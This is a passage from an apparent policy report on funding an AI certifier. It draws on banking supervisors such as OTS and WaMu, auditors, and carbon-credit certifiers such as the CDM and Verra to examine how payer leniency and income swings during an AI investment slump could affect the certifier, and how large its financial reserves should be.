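Messages between OTS and WaMu were friendly. In May 2007 the OTS director, John Reich, cancelled lunch with a colleague to have lunch with WaMu's chief executive, Kerry Killinger, whom he called "my largest constituent". Financial Planning's *Wamu Policing Slammed* quotes a longer version of the email that adds "asset-wise", so he may have meant WaMu's size rather than the fees it paid. The two were connected, because OTS based its fees partly on a thrift's size.

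In July 2008, Reich emailed Killinger that OTS would impose a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement to fix problems. He wrote that he would have preferred a milder measure, but thought anyone "looking over our shoulders" would probably be surprised that OTS hadn't already done this, as it usually did for a bank with WaMu's rating. Fear of exposure apparently pushed him to be stricter, but his email came five months after OTS had lowered the rating, and he took another two months to act. WaMu failed about three weeks later.

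The examiners were generally tougher than their superiors. James Vanasek, WaMu's chief risk officer in 2004 and 2005, testified that the examiners did a good job of finding and raising problems, and that he couldn't explain why senior officials didn't take a tougher line. The argument about money predicts this difference, because senior officials were responsible for the budget.

But some examiners also gave in for reasons unrelated to money. One wanted to lower WaMu's compliance rating in 2007 but thought OTS's standards were too vague for her to win. "I'm not up for the fight or the blood pressure problems," she wrote.

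OTS also made it harder for others to catch its mistakes. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, was WaMu's backup supervisor. In 2006 an OTS regional director told his staff that the FDIC could no longer take part in examinations of thrifts that OTS rated 1 or 2, the two best ratings on a five-point scale. OTS rated WaMu 2, which helped keep out the agency most likely to notice that the rating was too generous. The restriction may have come from a turf war rather than a plan to avoid scrutiny, but it made exposure less likely.

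### Whether the fees explain it

The subcommittee said only that the fees may have influenced OTS. When it asked why senior officials hadn't been tougher, several people brought up the $30 million in fees. Vanasek wondered whether the agency could have continued if WaMu had failed. The subcommittee thought OTS might also have feared that a strict decision would lead WaMu to change its charter and move to another supervisor. Its evidence was the size of the payments and other people's suspicions.

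OTS's leniency has other plausible explanations. WaMu was profitable until late 2007, and OTS examiners told investigators that they hadn't lowered its ratings because it was making money and borrowers were repaying their loans. The FDIC accepted the same rating until 2008, although its own analysts saw more risk in the bank than the rating suggested. The FDIC had a strong reason to be strict, because WaMu's failure could have used up its whole insurance fund.

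OTS was also lenient with IndyMac, a thrift that failed in July 2008 with $32 billion in assets, about a tenth of WaMu's. If IndyMac paid at the same rate as WaMu, it supplied only 1–2% of OTS's revenue. By the q, s, r test, with q at 10%, protecting that fee would have been worthwhile only if the chance of exposure was below about 0.2%. The Treasury's inspector general, who reviewed dozens of failures, said weak enforcement wasn't unique to WaMu or to OTS.

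The fees could still have mattered if OTS feared losing thrifts in general. A tough decision against one bank would have shown the others what to expect, so the fees at risk could have been far larger than that bank's own. A general policy of leniency would then make sense, even towards small payers. But it would also make sense if OTS believed that banks knew their own business best, and WaMu's chief risk officer from 2006 to 2008 said that OTS believed in self-regulation.

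The WaMu case is therefore good evidence that a supervisor can be very lenient with its largest payer without an open threat, but the evidence that the fee caused the leniency is fairly weak.

The test leaves out the chance that leniency causes a payer to fail. In 2008, OTS closed five failed thrifts with combined assets of $354 billion, and another seven with $350 billion were sold or went bankrupt. OTS lost these payers partly because it had let them take too many risks. If leniency raises the chance that a payer fails by f, the certifier gains from leniency only if (q − f) × s is greater than r. With q at 10%, f at 4% and s at 30%, the threshold falls from 3% to 1.8%. If f is as large as q, the certifier never gains. Leniency could also cause a frontier developer to fail, for example if a model that should never have passed caused damage that led to ruinous lawsuits.

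Congress then abolished OTS and gave most of its responsibilities to other bank supervisors, so r was a real risk. Reich had left before the Senate's April 2010 hearing.

### Countrywide's change of supervisor

Countrywide, one of the largest US mortgage lenders, changed its supervisor in 2007 by changing its charter. Its bank had been under the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which was also funded by fees. The Office of Thrift Supervision's *OTS Approves Countrywide Application* (2007) announced on 5 March that the bank could become a thrift and would keep its existing offices and main business. Countrywide planned to move $88.9 billion of assets to what "some say is a more tolerant" system, according to American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS*.

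If Countrywide paid at the same rate as WaMu, OTS gained about $9 million a year. This is a rough guess because the fee also depended on a thrift's condition and complexity. OTS had an interest in attracting such a large payer. UPI (2008), summarising an investigation by The Washington Post, described the supervisors as competing for the largest financial firms.

It is less clear whether Countrywide moved to get easier treatment. The Senate subcommittee gave the date of the move but no motive. Scott Polakoff, the deputy director of OTS, said the agency had told Countrywide not to expect leniency, according to the advocacy group Campaign for America's Future (2008), which quoted the Post. Critics in government and industry called the move a sign of "competition in laxity". The Center for Responsible Lending's *Neglect and Inaction* argued more generally that OTS and the OCC were reluctant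 to act because banks could switch regulators and take their fees with them. The center wanted Congress to create a new consumer agency, so it had a reason to portray the existing ones unfavorably.

Neither the OCC nor OTS ever filed a public enforcement action against Countrywide's bank, so it's hard to tell how much leniency the bank gained by moving between them. The two agencies may have been equally weak because they were competing with each other, or because nearly everyone underestimated the danger of these loans. In the same month as the move, the FDIC ordered a smaller lender, Fremont Investment & Loan, to stop its subprime lending. The FDIC didn't depend on supervision fees and had to pay when insured banks failed. But Fremont was a different company in a different condition, so the comparison is only suggestive.

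Countrywide is still strong evidence for one premise, that a large firm can change supervisors almost at once while keeping the same buildings and customers. An AI developer could do that only if it had another certifier to go to.

### Supervisors who take turns at the same bank

A better study of leniency would compare how different supervisors treat the same bank. American law makes this possible because federal and state supervisors take turns examining some banks at fixed intervals. Neither chooses when to visit, so the difference between their ratings can't come from one of them getting the weaker banks.

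Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal supervisors downgrade a bank almost twice as often as state supervisors do. State supervisors also reverse some of the downgrades. Both apply identical rules to the same bank, so the gap comes from the supervisors and their institutions.

*Inconsistent Regulators* (2012), a version of the same research, attributed state supervisors' leniency to the greater weight they gave the local economy and, to some extent, to their having fewer resources. It found no support for the idea that they were lenient in the hope of jobs in the industry. Their leniency sounds like what a fee-dependent certifier would do, but the paper found other causes. Slides from 2026, *Supervising Failing Banks*, still use this rotation and state examiners' greater leniency to measure the effects of stricter supervision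 in a crisis.

For an AI certifier, concern for the local economy could matter as much as the fee. A government body in California or London might go easy on a developer that employs thousands of people there, even if taxpayers funded the body entirely. An international body would be further from those pressures, and research on banks suggests that this distance helps. *Supranational supervision* finds that local supervisors gave larger banks preferential treatment, and that moving banks to a central supervisor removed it. The banks' risk models also became less informative under the central supervisor, and some of the riskiest lending moved to smaller banks. An international certifier might likewise treat Google and a start-up more equally but know less about both.

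Personal connections can also produce leniency without any deal. In *Regulatory Connections and Public Subsidies*, Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage (2023) found that nearly a third of US banks had at least one director who had been a bank regulator or had advised one. These banks received weaker discipline and shifted more of their risk to the public safety net. The researchers thought the connections biased regulators, and argued against two other explanations: that favours were exchanged, and that the directors knew how to evade the rules.

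If an AI certifier hires most of its testers from OpenAI and Google, which have much of the expertise, it may go easy on both even if neither pays it anything. An investigator who found that the certifier favoured its largest payer would therefore have to rule out favouritism by testers towards their former employer before attributing the leniency to money.

### Auditors and rating agencies

Auditors and credit rating agencies are the usual cautionary examples of companies paying for their own checks. Koivula and Tlaie use the example of Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron on top of the audit fee. According to Koivula and Tlaie, Andersen ignored the fraud to avoid upsetting a valuable client.

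Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, but a certifier's staff may know that exposure of their leniency would destroy the organization and still think exposure unlikely. One collapse also can't show how auditors usually behave, because cases where an auditor stood up to a large client rarely make the news. Large clients may get stricter audits, since their failures attract the most attention.

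Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think the closest comparison to AI companies funding their own evaluators is bond issuers paying rating agencies to grade their bonds. They argue that this system damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison fits evaluators that developers hire individually, but it fits a sole certifier less well, because a bond issuer that expects a bad grade from one agency can often go to another.

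### A certifier without competitors

Banks could choose among supervisors, and companies can choose among auditors and rating agencies. If the law recognises only one AI certifier and requires its certificate, a developer cannot switch to another. A strict decision might then raise the chance of a developer leaving by 1 percentage point instead of 10. In that case, leniency towards a developer that provides 30% of the budget would benefit the certifier financially only if the chance of exposure was below 0.3%. By this measure, most of the evidence from banking overstates the danger.

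But a developer that can't leave may be able to get rid of the requirement. Suppose a strict decision adds a 1% chance that the developer persuades its government to make certification voluntary, and that the certifier then loses all its income. This gives a threshold of 1%, more than three times the threshold from the risk of losing the fee. The developer's share of the budget hardly matters here, so a company that pays 5% but has direct access to the president could be more dangerous to the certifier than one that pays 40%.

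The risk of losing its mandate is a sole certifier's strongest reason to be lenient, and a certifier funded entirely by taxpayers would face that risk too. Changing who pays would remove only the pressure that comes from fees.

A developer can also withhold access to its models. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant evaluators this access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get access to the next model. The company doesn't need to explain why, and the evaluator can't tell whether the report or a tight schedule was the reason. This makes withholding access a very effective implicit threat, and a more credible one than a threat to stop paying, since the developer loses nothing by refusing access if certification is voluntary.

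Leniency might also be less likely to be exposed in AI than in banking. Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science for testing frontier models, and that testers don't report the uncertainty in their results. If a standard allows a model to help with a cyberattack only "rarely", and it helps in 12 tests out of 100, two honest reviewers could disagree about whether it passes. A director who preferred the milder answer could defend it indefinitely. OTS examiners had a similar problem with loan errors. One of them calculated that tolerating an error rate of 20% would let $4.8 billion of faulty loans through without criticism, compared with about $600 million at 2.5%. The examiner in charge of WaMu replied by email that OTS's standards on acceptable error rates were outdated and unclear.

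However, once a developer releases a model, thousands of people outside the certifier start testing it. Outsiders couldn't check WaMu's loan files that easily. If the certificate said the model wouldn't help with cyberattacks and hackers used it for them the next week, the mistake would be public. The certifier therefore has more reason to be careful about released models than about those a company uses only internally, where a lenient decision could stay hidden for years.

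SAFA would be more exposed to implicit threats than a sole certifier with legal backing, because no law would require its founders to stay. If the founders also control its board and budget, they can vote on its funding and won't need to hint at cuts.

SAFA might also qualify private auditors instead of testing models itself. Competition would then return, even with a single body setting the qualifications, because developers could choose among the approved auditors. Suppose an auditor has annual revenue of $6 million, half of it from one developer. If a harsh report adds a 20% chance of losing that contract, leniency is more profitable for the auditor unless the chance of exposure is at least 10%. The certifier could be strict in its own decisions and still issue certificates based on lenient audits.

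## How fee income would follow AI investment up and down

If the whole AI industry cut back at once, a certifier could lose much of its income even if it kept all its paying clients. The loss would depend mostly on what the certifier charged for, because some parts of the AI business shrink much faster than others.

### Fixing the total or fixing the rate

The fee keys described earlier divide a total that the certifier has already chosen. If it needs $200 million and Lab C has 40% of AI revenue, Lab C owes $80 million whether the industry is doing well or badly. The certifier could instead fix a rate, such as 0.05% of capital spending, and limit its budget to what that brings in.

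If the certifier charges a fixed rate, its income rises and falls with the industry. If it sets a fixed total instead, it bills the same amount when the industry shrinks, but the bills grow relative to the developers' business. If five developers together spend $400 billion a year on capital, a $200 million total is 0.05% of their spending, and it becomes 0.1% if their spending halves.

An investment slump that lowers the certificate's value could end a voluntary scheme, though it would have little effect on a developer that needs the certificate to sell its models. In the earlier example of a scheme that unravelled, the five developers would together have paid up to $298 million, so unequal fees could have covered the $200 million cost. If a slump cut the certificate's value to each of them by a third, they would together pay at most $199 million, which would fall short of the cost however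 the fees were divided.

### How fast each measure moves

Capital spending swings more than revenue because most of it pays for growth. Suppose a developer's customers need 100 units of computing power this year and 150 next year, so it buys 50. If demand then grows by 20%, to 180, it buys only 30, which is 40% less than the year before. Economists call this the accelerator effect. A certifier that set its fees in proportion to capital spending could therefore lose income when AI growth slowed, even if AI was still growing.

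Construction contracts reduce this effect a little. A developer with half-built data centres will probably finish some of them even after its revenue falls, so its capital spending might stay high for about a year and then drop sharply.

Training can stop faster than construction, since a developer can cancel or shrink a training run within weeks. A certifier that charges per run would also have few runs to charge for. Suppose five developers start eight large runs a year between them and pay a $25 million fee for each. If two runs slip from December to February, the certifier loses $50 million of that year's income. If developers stopped training after a serious accident, the certifier would lose its income just when governments wanted more tests.

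Revenue usually falls more slowly than investment, because customers have subscriptions and contracts, and many rely on the product. But revenue can also move in the opposite direction to the certifier's workload. If a price war halves the price of using a model and use rises by 60%, revenue falls by 20% while the certifier has more use to monitor.

A fee charged as a percentage of profit could bring in nothing during a slump. Suppose the five developers have AI revenue of $250 billion and costs of $200 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. In the slump, revenue falls by 10% to $225 billion, while costs rise to $230 billion because the developers are still writing off the machines they bought in the boom. They now have a loss of $5 billion.

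The table puts these together with invented numbers. Each rate would bring in $200 million in the boom year.

| What the certifier charges for | Rate | Boom year | Slump year | Certifier's income in the slump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 0.05% | $400 billion | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Spending on training runs | 0.4% | $50 billion | $20 billion | $80 million |
| AI revenue | 0.08% | $250 billion | $225 billion | $180 million |
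| Profit | 0.4% | $50 billion | –$5 billion | $0 |

Basing fees on old accounts, as ESMA does, would delay the fall in income without making it smaller. If developers paid in 2029 according to what they spent in 2027, a certifier would know in early 2028 that its income would halve in 2029, which is useful warning. Developers would dislike paying fees in 2028 based on their spending in the 2026 boom.

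### A levy of 0.05% of capital spending

In 2025, Koivula and Tlaie proposed that the leading AI companies pay 0.05% of their capital spending "related to general-purpose AI development" into a common fund, which would then choose and pay independent assessors. They expected this to raise about $10 million to $50 million from each company, based on capital spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. They favored this partly because the fund would grow automatically as AI development sped up.

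Income from a 0.05% levy on capital spending would have grown quickly. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion in 2025, which would have yielded $205 million. By mid-2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year, which would yield $363 million. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collected the latest forecasts at the end of October, and they total $720–740 billion, or $360–370 million in levies. Amazon would owe $110 million, Alphabet about $100 million, Microsoft $85 million and Meta about $70 million. Each of these bills alone would exceed Koivula and Tlaie's range.

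These are upper bounds, because the levy would cover only AI spending, and the companies also build other things, such as Amazon's warehouses. If half of the spending counted, the four would owe $180–185 million, close to the invented certifier's whole budget. Each company would have to report its own AI share and would have an incentive to report a low one.

Even estimates of total capital spending differ. Fitzgerald puts the four companies' spending in the first nine months of 2026 at over $515 billion, while a Turkish article, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, puts it at $496.7 billion. The gap probably comes from whether they count leased equipment. This gap would change the levy by about $9 million, enough to employ 30 people at the $300,000 salary assumed earlier.

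The bigger problem is that the certifier might hire more staff as its income rose. Fitzgerald's comparisons imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024, so the levy would have grown from $125 million to about $365 million in two years. A certifier that hired to match would be in serious trouble if spending returned to its 2024 level, which nobody considered a slump, because its income would fall by two-thirds.

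A single company's payments could swing even more. SpaceX planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026 and $278 billion in 2027, mostly in its Colossus data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which cites the Financial Times. If the levy applied to all of that investment, SpaceX's payment would rise from $44 million to $139 million in a year. The certifier would then have to decide whether to hire 300 people based on a plan that SpaceX could drop.

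### Whether a slump is coming

In early November 2026, spending was still rising fast. The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. He notes that Microsoft cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion, but it did so because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, so the cut is little evidence of weaker demand. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses. Amazon's cloud revenue grew by 39%. Bank of America thinks the large data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*. A 0.05% fee on that amount would raise about $580 million.

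The worrying evidence is that investment now takes nearly all the cash the four companies' businesses generate. In the first nine months of 2025, the businesses generated $144 billion more cash than the companies invested. In the same months of 2026, the difference was $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish article. Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent over $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more cash than they brought in during the third quarter, whereas a year earlier they brought in $36.4 billion more than they spent.

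The companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published these results, and Alphabet's shares fell by 13%. Alphabet's managers admitted that they couldn't yet earn as much advertising money from AI answers and the Gemini chatbot as from ordinary search links.

Falling share prices are fairly weak evidence of a slump, since they have many possible causes and LaC News24 reports record profits for the same quarter. The borrowing matters more, because a company that needs new loans every year may have to cut back as soon as lenders lose confidence, while one that invests its own profits can keep going even if investors doubt it. Five large technology companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America's estimate for 2027 implies that the data-centre operators will be about $163 billion short of cash. There is little sign that a slump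 has begun, but if one did, capital spending could probably fall faster than it could have in 2024.

### Why more payers would not steady the income

Adding payers steadies fee income well when the payers' good and bad years are unrelated, because those years partly cancel out. AI developers' good and bad years are probably closely related, so adding more developers would probably help less.

Suppose there are n equal payers, and what each one pays typically swings by 40% from year to year (the standard deviation). Let ρ be the correlation between any two payers. It is 0 if their swings are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Each payer supplies 1/n of the income, so its own swings contribute 0.4²/n² to the variance of the total, and there are n payers. Each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of payers contributes another ρ × 0.4²/n². Adding these up and taking the square root gives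 the swing in total income:

swing in total income = 40% × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n)

| Number of equal payers | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 18% | 27% | 35% |
| 45 | 6% | 22% | 34% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 22% | 33% |

Going from five payers to 45 would cut the swing in fee income by two-thirds if their payments were uncorrelated, but by only about one percentage point if the correlation (ρ) were 0.7. Adding payers can't reduce the swing below 40% times the square root of ρ, because that part comes from the industry as a whole.

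The formula also works for unequal payers if n is the effective number of payers and all payers have the same swing and the same correlation. The five-company example has 4.4 effective payers, which gives a 35% swing in total fee income. In an ordinary bad year, one standard deviation below normal, the certifier would lose about $70 million of its $200 million, more than it would lose if its largest payer left.

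The 0.7 is an assumption, but it is reasonable to expect a high number because the developers sell to many of the same customers, raise money from many of the same investors and buy chips from a few suppliers. All four of Fitzgerald's companies raised their spending plans between January and July 2026. Their finances are also becoming more closely linked. Finance.ua reports that Meta plans to issue $95 billion of securities with backing from the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, so trouble at Meta would spread to companies that its rivals depend on. But the correlation is surely below 1, since Microsoft's shares barely moved when Alphabet's fell by 13%.

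A longer list of payers would still limit the loss if one left, since losing one of 45 equal payers would cut the certifier's income by 2.2%, compared with 20% if it had only five. But to steady its income in an AI investment slump, the certifier needs payers whose money doesn't come from AI.

### Work that outlasts the income

A fall in AI investment would reduce the certifier's fee income without reducing all of its work. It would probably have fewer new models to test, because developers that are short of money release fewer of them, but it would still have to monitor the models that people already use.

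Suppose developers release 20 models a year and each stays in use for three years, so 60 are in use at any time. The certifier spends $120 million a year testing new models and $80 million monitoring all 60, and a levy on developers' capital spending covers the full $200 million. Then a slump halves both the number of releases and the income from the levy. In the first year, the certifier tests 10 models for $60 million and monitors the 50 in use for $67 million, so it has $100 million to cover $127 million of work. The gap falls to $13 million in the second year and closes in the third, as older models go out of use.

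That adds up to a shortfall of $40 million, but the real one could be larger. The example assumes that the certifier can halve its testing costs immediately, although most of them are salaries, and that monitoring a model costs the same in a slump. Monitoring could cost more because developers catch many problems themselves, and a company that has to save money may cut its safety staff. Microsoft offered voluntary departure to about 60,000 workers in autumn 2026 while it was still bringing in more cash than it spent, so a company losing money would probably make much deeper cuts. If the certifier had to spend 50% more on each model to make up for such cuts, the shortfall would be $60 million in the first year, $40 million in the second, and $20 million in the third and every year after that.

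Some of the certifier's costs would fall in a slump, because computing power would get cheaper and experienced testers laid off by AI companies would be easier to hire. A certifier with savings could take advantage of this, but one whose fees were a percentage of developers' capital spending would be laying off its own testers at the same time.

### The Clean Development Mechanism after carbon prices fell

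The United Nations has run an international certifier, the Clean Development Mechanism, funded by fees from the projects it certified. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, rich countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects that cut greenhouse gases in poorer countries. The Mechanism checked these projects and issued the credits. It charges 10 cents a credit for the first 15,000 a project requests in a year and 20 cents for each one after that. By 2008 these and other fees covered its costs.

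Then the price of credits collapsed. IPS's *Q&A* (2014) attributes the collapse to weak demand from rich countries, whose targets hadn't risen much and whose economies had slowed. IPS's *Developing World Pushes for Rescue of U.N. Carbon Credit Fund* (2013) reports that delegates, mostly from Africa and other developing regions, asked for a special fund to save the mechanism.

The fees held up at first. The mechanism collected $32.7 million in 2013, not far below the $35 million it had projected, according to *Financial resources*, a report by the UN climate secretariat (UNFCCC). It charged a fee for each credit, so a lower credit price didn't directly reduce what it was owed.

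But many project owners stopped paying. At that time the fee was due after the mechanism had issued the credits but before owners could trade them, so an owner who saw no buyer could leave the credits untraded and the fee unpaid. By August 2018 the unpaid fees had reached $60.9 million, nearly twice the income of 2013. UNFCCC's *Status of CDM-MAP 2024–2025 implementation* reports that $46.4 million was still outstanding at the end of 2025, on 235.6 million credits for which the staff had finished all the work. Since 2018, owners have had to pay when they request the credits. An AI certifier that billed after testing a model could also go unpaid if the developer had since cancelled the release.

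Income later fell much further, to $8.9 million in 2023, $3.7 million in 2024 and $1.25 million in 2025. The price crash wasn't the only cause. By then owners could claim credits only for emissions cuts made by the end of 2020, and the treaty's successor, the Paris Agreement, had its own mechanism. These years therefore show how slowly a certifier's costs fall, though not how fast a slump alone would drain it. Spending fell only from $11.4 million to $7.7 million, and in 2025 the mechanism spent about $6 for every dollar it collected. That year it received 35 requests to issue credits for individual projects instead of the 300 it had expected, but it still had to run its registry, hold board meetings and supervise 25 accredited auditing firms.

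The 2023 plan in UNFCCC (2022) had 21.8% fewer staff than in 2021 but only 9.5% lower staff costs. UNFCCC's *Presentation on CMP agenda item 05* estimates that winding up the mechanism would cost between $9.8 million and $21.3 million from 2026 onwards, depending on when it stops, and that it might also have to refund $10 million in fees that projects had paid in advance. It can afford this only because it saved money in the good years. An AI certifier would have similar obligations, including paying staff pensions and safely storing confidential test results about models still in use.

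### Verra's expansion after its income peaked

Verra, an American non-profit, is the world's largest certifier of carbon credits. It works mostly in the voluntary market, where companies buy credits without being legally required to. Its income and spending moved in opposite directions for three years, according to tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Verra*.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus or loss |
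|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $13.9 million | $6.9 million | $7.0 million |
| 2020 | $20.8 million | $9.8 million | $11.0 million |
| 2021 | $40.5 million | $17.6 million | $22.9 million |
| 2022 | $32.4 million | $26.3 million | $6.2 million |
| 2023 | $29.8 million | $39.1 million | –$9.3 million |
| 2024 | $27.8 million | $47.1 million | –$19.4 million |

Verra's revenue fell by 31% from its peak, about as much as the certifier with five closely related payers would lose in an ordinary bad year. Verra would still have made a surplus in 2024 if it had kept spending at its 2021 level. It lost money because its expenses rose by 168% from 2021 to 2024.

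Some of this was probably overdue, because a certifier whose income has tripled in two years has a lot of work to catch up on. But Verra also explained in 2025 that its leaders had deliberately treated 2024 as an investment year because several outside analyses predicted a fairly quick market recovery. When the recovery didn't come, Rambharos, who had become chief executive a few months earlier, announced in October 2024 that Verra would cut roughly a quarter of its workforce. After the cuts, expenses fell by about a third in 2025, revenue rose above $30 million and the loss shrank to about $1 million, according to unaudited figures in Verra (2026).

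Verra's fee also protected it from the worst of the slump. The value of voluntary carbon credit sales fell by 61% in 2023, according to Axios (2024), while Verra's revenue fell by 8%. Its main income is a fee on each credit it certifies, which it raised to 20 cents in March 2023, according to *Verra records largest ever loss of more than US$9 million* by REDD-Monitor, a newsletter that is very critical of carbon trading. Climate Focus' *Voluntary Carbon Market 2024 Review* (2025) reports that the number of new credits across ten registries fell by only 13%, from 353 million tonnes' worth in 2022 to 308 million in 2023. If Verra had charged a percentage of sales, and sales of its own credits had also fallen by 61%, its revenue would have fallen from $32 million to about $13 million.

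The nearest equivalent for an AI certifier would be a fixed price per model reviewed. It would be steadier than a percentage of capital spending, but REDD-Monitor's objection to Verra's fee would also apply. A certifier that earns more by approving more has a reason to approve too much, especially when money is short.

Verra made the cuts while it still had plenty of work. That same month, Carbon Pulse's *Backlog of projects in Verra pipeline raises concern* (2024) reported a growing queue of projects waiting for review. Verra was also dealing with problems in its earlier approvals. In August 2024 it revoked 37 rice-growing projects after a 17-month review, and in October it cancelled 5 million credits from a cookstove developer. The developer's former chief, who had once sat on Verra's board, faced fraud charges, which he denies.

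Verra responded to its loss of staff with a new system in which algorithms and staff sort projects by risk and reviewers spend less time on the low-risk ones, according to Climate Home News' *Verra’s plan to review carbon credits faster with fewer staff*. The head of the department that runs the reviews said this would make up for the lost staff. A Verra spokesperson said the system had been in development for some time and was meant to focus scrutiny where the risks were. Joe Eisen, who runs the Rainforest Foundation UK, pointed to more projects, fewer people to check them and more commercial pressure to issue credits.

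Both sides may be right. An AI certifier should sort models by risk even when it has plenty of money. But if it starts doing so in the same month that it lays off a quarter of its staff, outsiders can't tell whether it decided that some models needed less testing or could no longer afford to test them. It could become lenient even if no developer hinted that it should.

Verra's slump was also partly of its own making. Simon Counsell, a researcher who has criticised one of its projects, blames Verra's financial trouble on inadequate oversight, and buyers had read for years that many credits exaggerated their benefits. An AI certifier's income would probably be less sensitive to its own mistakes, because a hospital can see whether a model is useful, while a carbon credit is worth almost nothing to a buyer who doubts the certifier. But a disaster involving a certified model could frighten customers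 and investors away from the whole industry, and the certifier's income would fall with the industry's.

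## Protections against losing a payer and against a slump

Verra lost almost $29 million in 2023 and 2024, but its surpluses in the previous four years totaled $47 million, so it could cover the losses from savings. Savings are the simplest protection for an AI certifier too. An operating reserve, which is money set aside to cover spending when income falls, works the same way whether one payer stops paying or the whole industry cuts back.

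### How large a reserve to hold

The invented certifier spends $200 million a year. Suppose it wants to be able to operate for two years without cutting spending, which might be enough time to find new payers or persuade governments to help.

If the certifier's largest payer leaves, it loses $60 million a year and needs $120 million. If an AI slump cuts its income by 35%, it loses $70 million a year and needs $140 million. If both happen, the slump cuts the four remaining payers' fees from $140 million to $91 million. The certifier is then short by $109 million a year and needs $218 million, or about 13 months' spending. That is less than the $260 million total for the two separate cases because a developer that has already left can't also cut its payments.

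Saving only for the worse of the two would be risky because both could happen at once. In a voluntary scheme, a slump makes the certificate worth less to developers, so a payer is more likely to leave during one. A slump could also cut income by more than 35%. If fees were a percentage of capital spending and that spending halved, the certifier would need $200 million for the slump alone.

If the certifier cut its second-year spending to $150 million, its combined need would fall from $218 million to $168 million. But it would have to lay off testers, who might be hard to hire back.

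If the certifier saved $10 million a year, it would need 12 years to build a reserve of $120 million and almost 22 years to build one of $218 million, ignoring interest. A 20% surcharge on every fee would raise $40 million a year and reach $218 million in about five and a half years. Developers would mind the surcharge least during a boom, so the certifier should start saving as soon as it opens.

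### What ICANN and WIPO keep in reserve

ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates the internet's domain names, gets most of its income from small fees on each name that people register. ICANN's *Repurposing of SFICR and Investment Policy Update* (2026) describes a minimum reserve of 12 months' budgeted operating expenses and proposes a target of 16 months and a maximum of 21. The target is above the minimum so that ICANN can absorb a market downturn, and anything over the maximum goes to other uses. The board approved the target and the maximum in May 2026, according to ICANN's *Finance and Planning Update* (2026). Commenters disagreed on the right levels but generally worried that the balance would be too high. The reserve held $222 million at the end of April, about 16.5 months of the next year's budgeted cash spending.

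The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the UN agency that runs the international patent filing system, has aimed for much smaller reserves. In WIPO (2015), its secretariat proposed raising the reserve target from 18.5% to about 22% of two years' spending, or from roughly four months to just over five, partly because WIPO was becoming more dependent on patent filing fees. In 2006, the agency's external auditor had recommended six months. The 2015 figure was a proposal, so the current target may be different.

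The table applies these policies to the certifier with a $200 million budget and shows how many months each reserve would last without cuts.

| Reserve policy | Size of reserve | Largest payer leaves | Income falls 35% | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WIPO's 2015 proposal | $88 million | 18 | 15 | 10 |
| ICANN's minimum | $200 million | 40 | 34 | 22 |
| ICANN's target | $267 million | 53 | 46 | 29 |
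| ICANN's maximum | $350 million | 70 | 60 | 39 |

ICANN and WIPO both face smaller dangers than an AI certifier would. ICANN's income was steady, at $150 million in each of its 2023 and 2024 financial years and $155 million in 2025. WIPO's *Program of Work and Budget for 2026/27* attributes 96% of its expected income to fees, but the agency serves hundreds of thousands of innovators and creators a year, so losing any one of them would do it little harm. An AI certifier should therefore aim closer to ICANN's target than to WIPO's.

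The certifier shouldn't copy ICANN's investments, though. Under its policy (ICANN, 2025), ICANN puts growth ahead of safety in its reserve fund and aims to hold 35% of the money in shares. ICANN acknowledges that an economic downturn could reduce both its investments and its fees. This problem would be extreme for an AI certifier, because AI companies make up so much of the stock market. If shares fell by 40% in an AI crash, a $218 million reserve invested this way would lose about $31 million just as the certifier started to need it. Short-term government bonds would earn less in good years but would probably hold their value.

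The certifier also needs a way to decide when it can spend the reserve. ICANN's board must approve any use, except that its finance committee can release up to $5 million in an emergency if it tells the board within seven days. If developers sat on an AI certifier's board, they could stop it from spending money it had saved in case they left. A rule that released the money automatically, for example whenever income fell 10% below budget, would avoid this.

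ICANN had some luck in building its reserve. In 2018 its board adopted an eight-year plan to bring the fund up to 12 months' spending, and according to ICANN the fund reached that level in about two years. Of the $60 million added, $13 million came from investment gains and $36 million from auction proceeds, a source of money that an AI certifier would not have.

A cheaper protection is to budget on a pessimistic income forecast, as WIPO does. It based its 2026/27 fee estimates on the low case in its chief economist's forecast, and planned to spend 885 million Swiss francs out of an expected income of 945 million. Most of the difference goes on accounting items such as staff benefits, which leaves a surplus of 7.6 million. If the patent business does better than the low case, WIPO can save more. Verra, by contrast, spent heavily in 2024 because it expected a recovery.

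A reserve also makes implicit threats somewhat less effective. The certifier's long-term reason to be lenient hardly changes, because it still loses the developer's money every year after the reserve runs out. But a director who expects to leave in three years and has two years' funding in reserve has much less to fear from a strict decision.

### Dividing a departed payer's share among the rest

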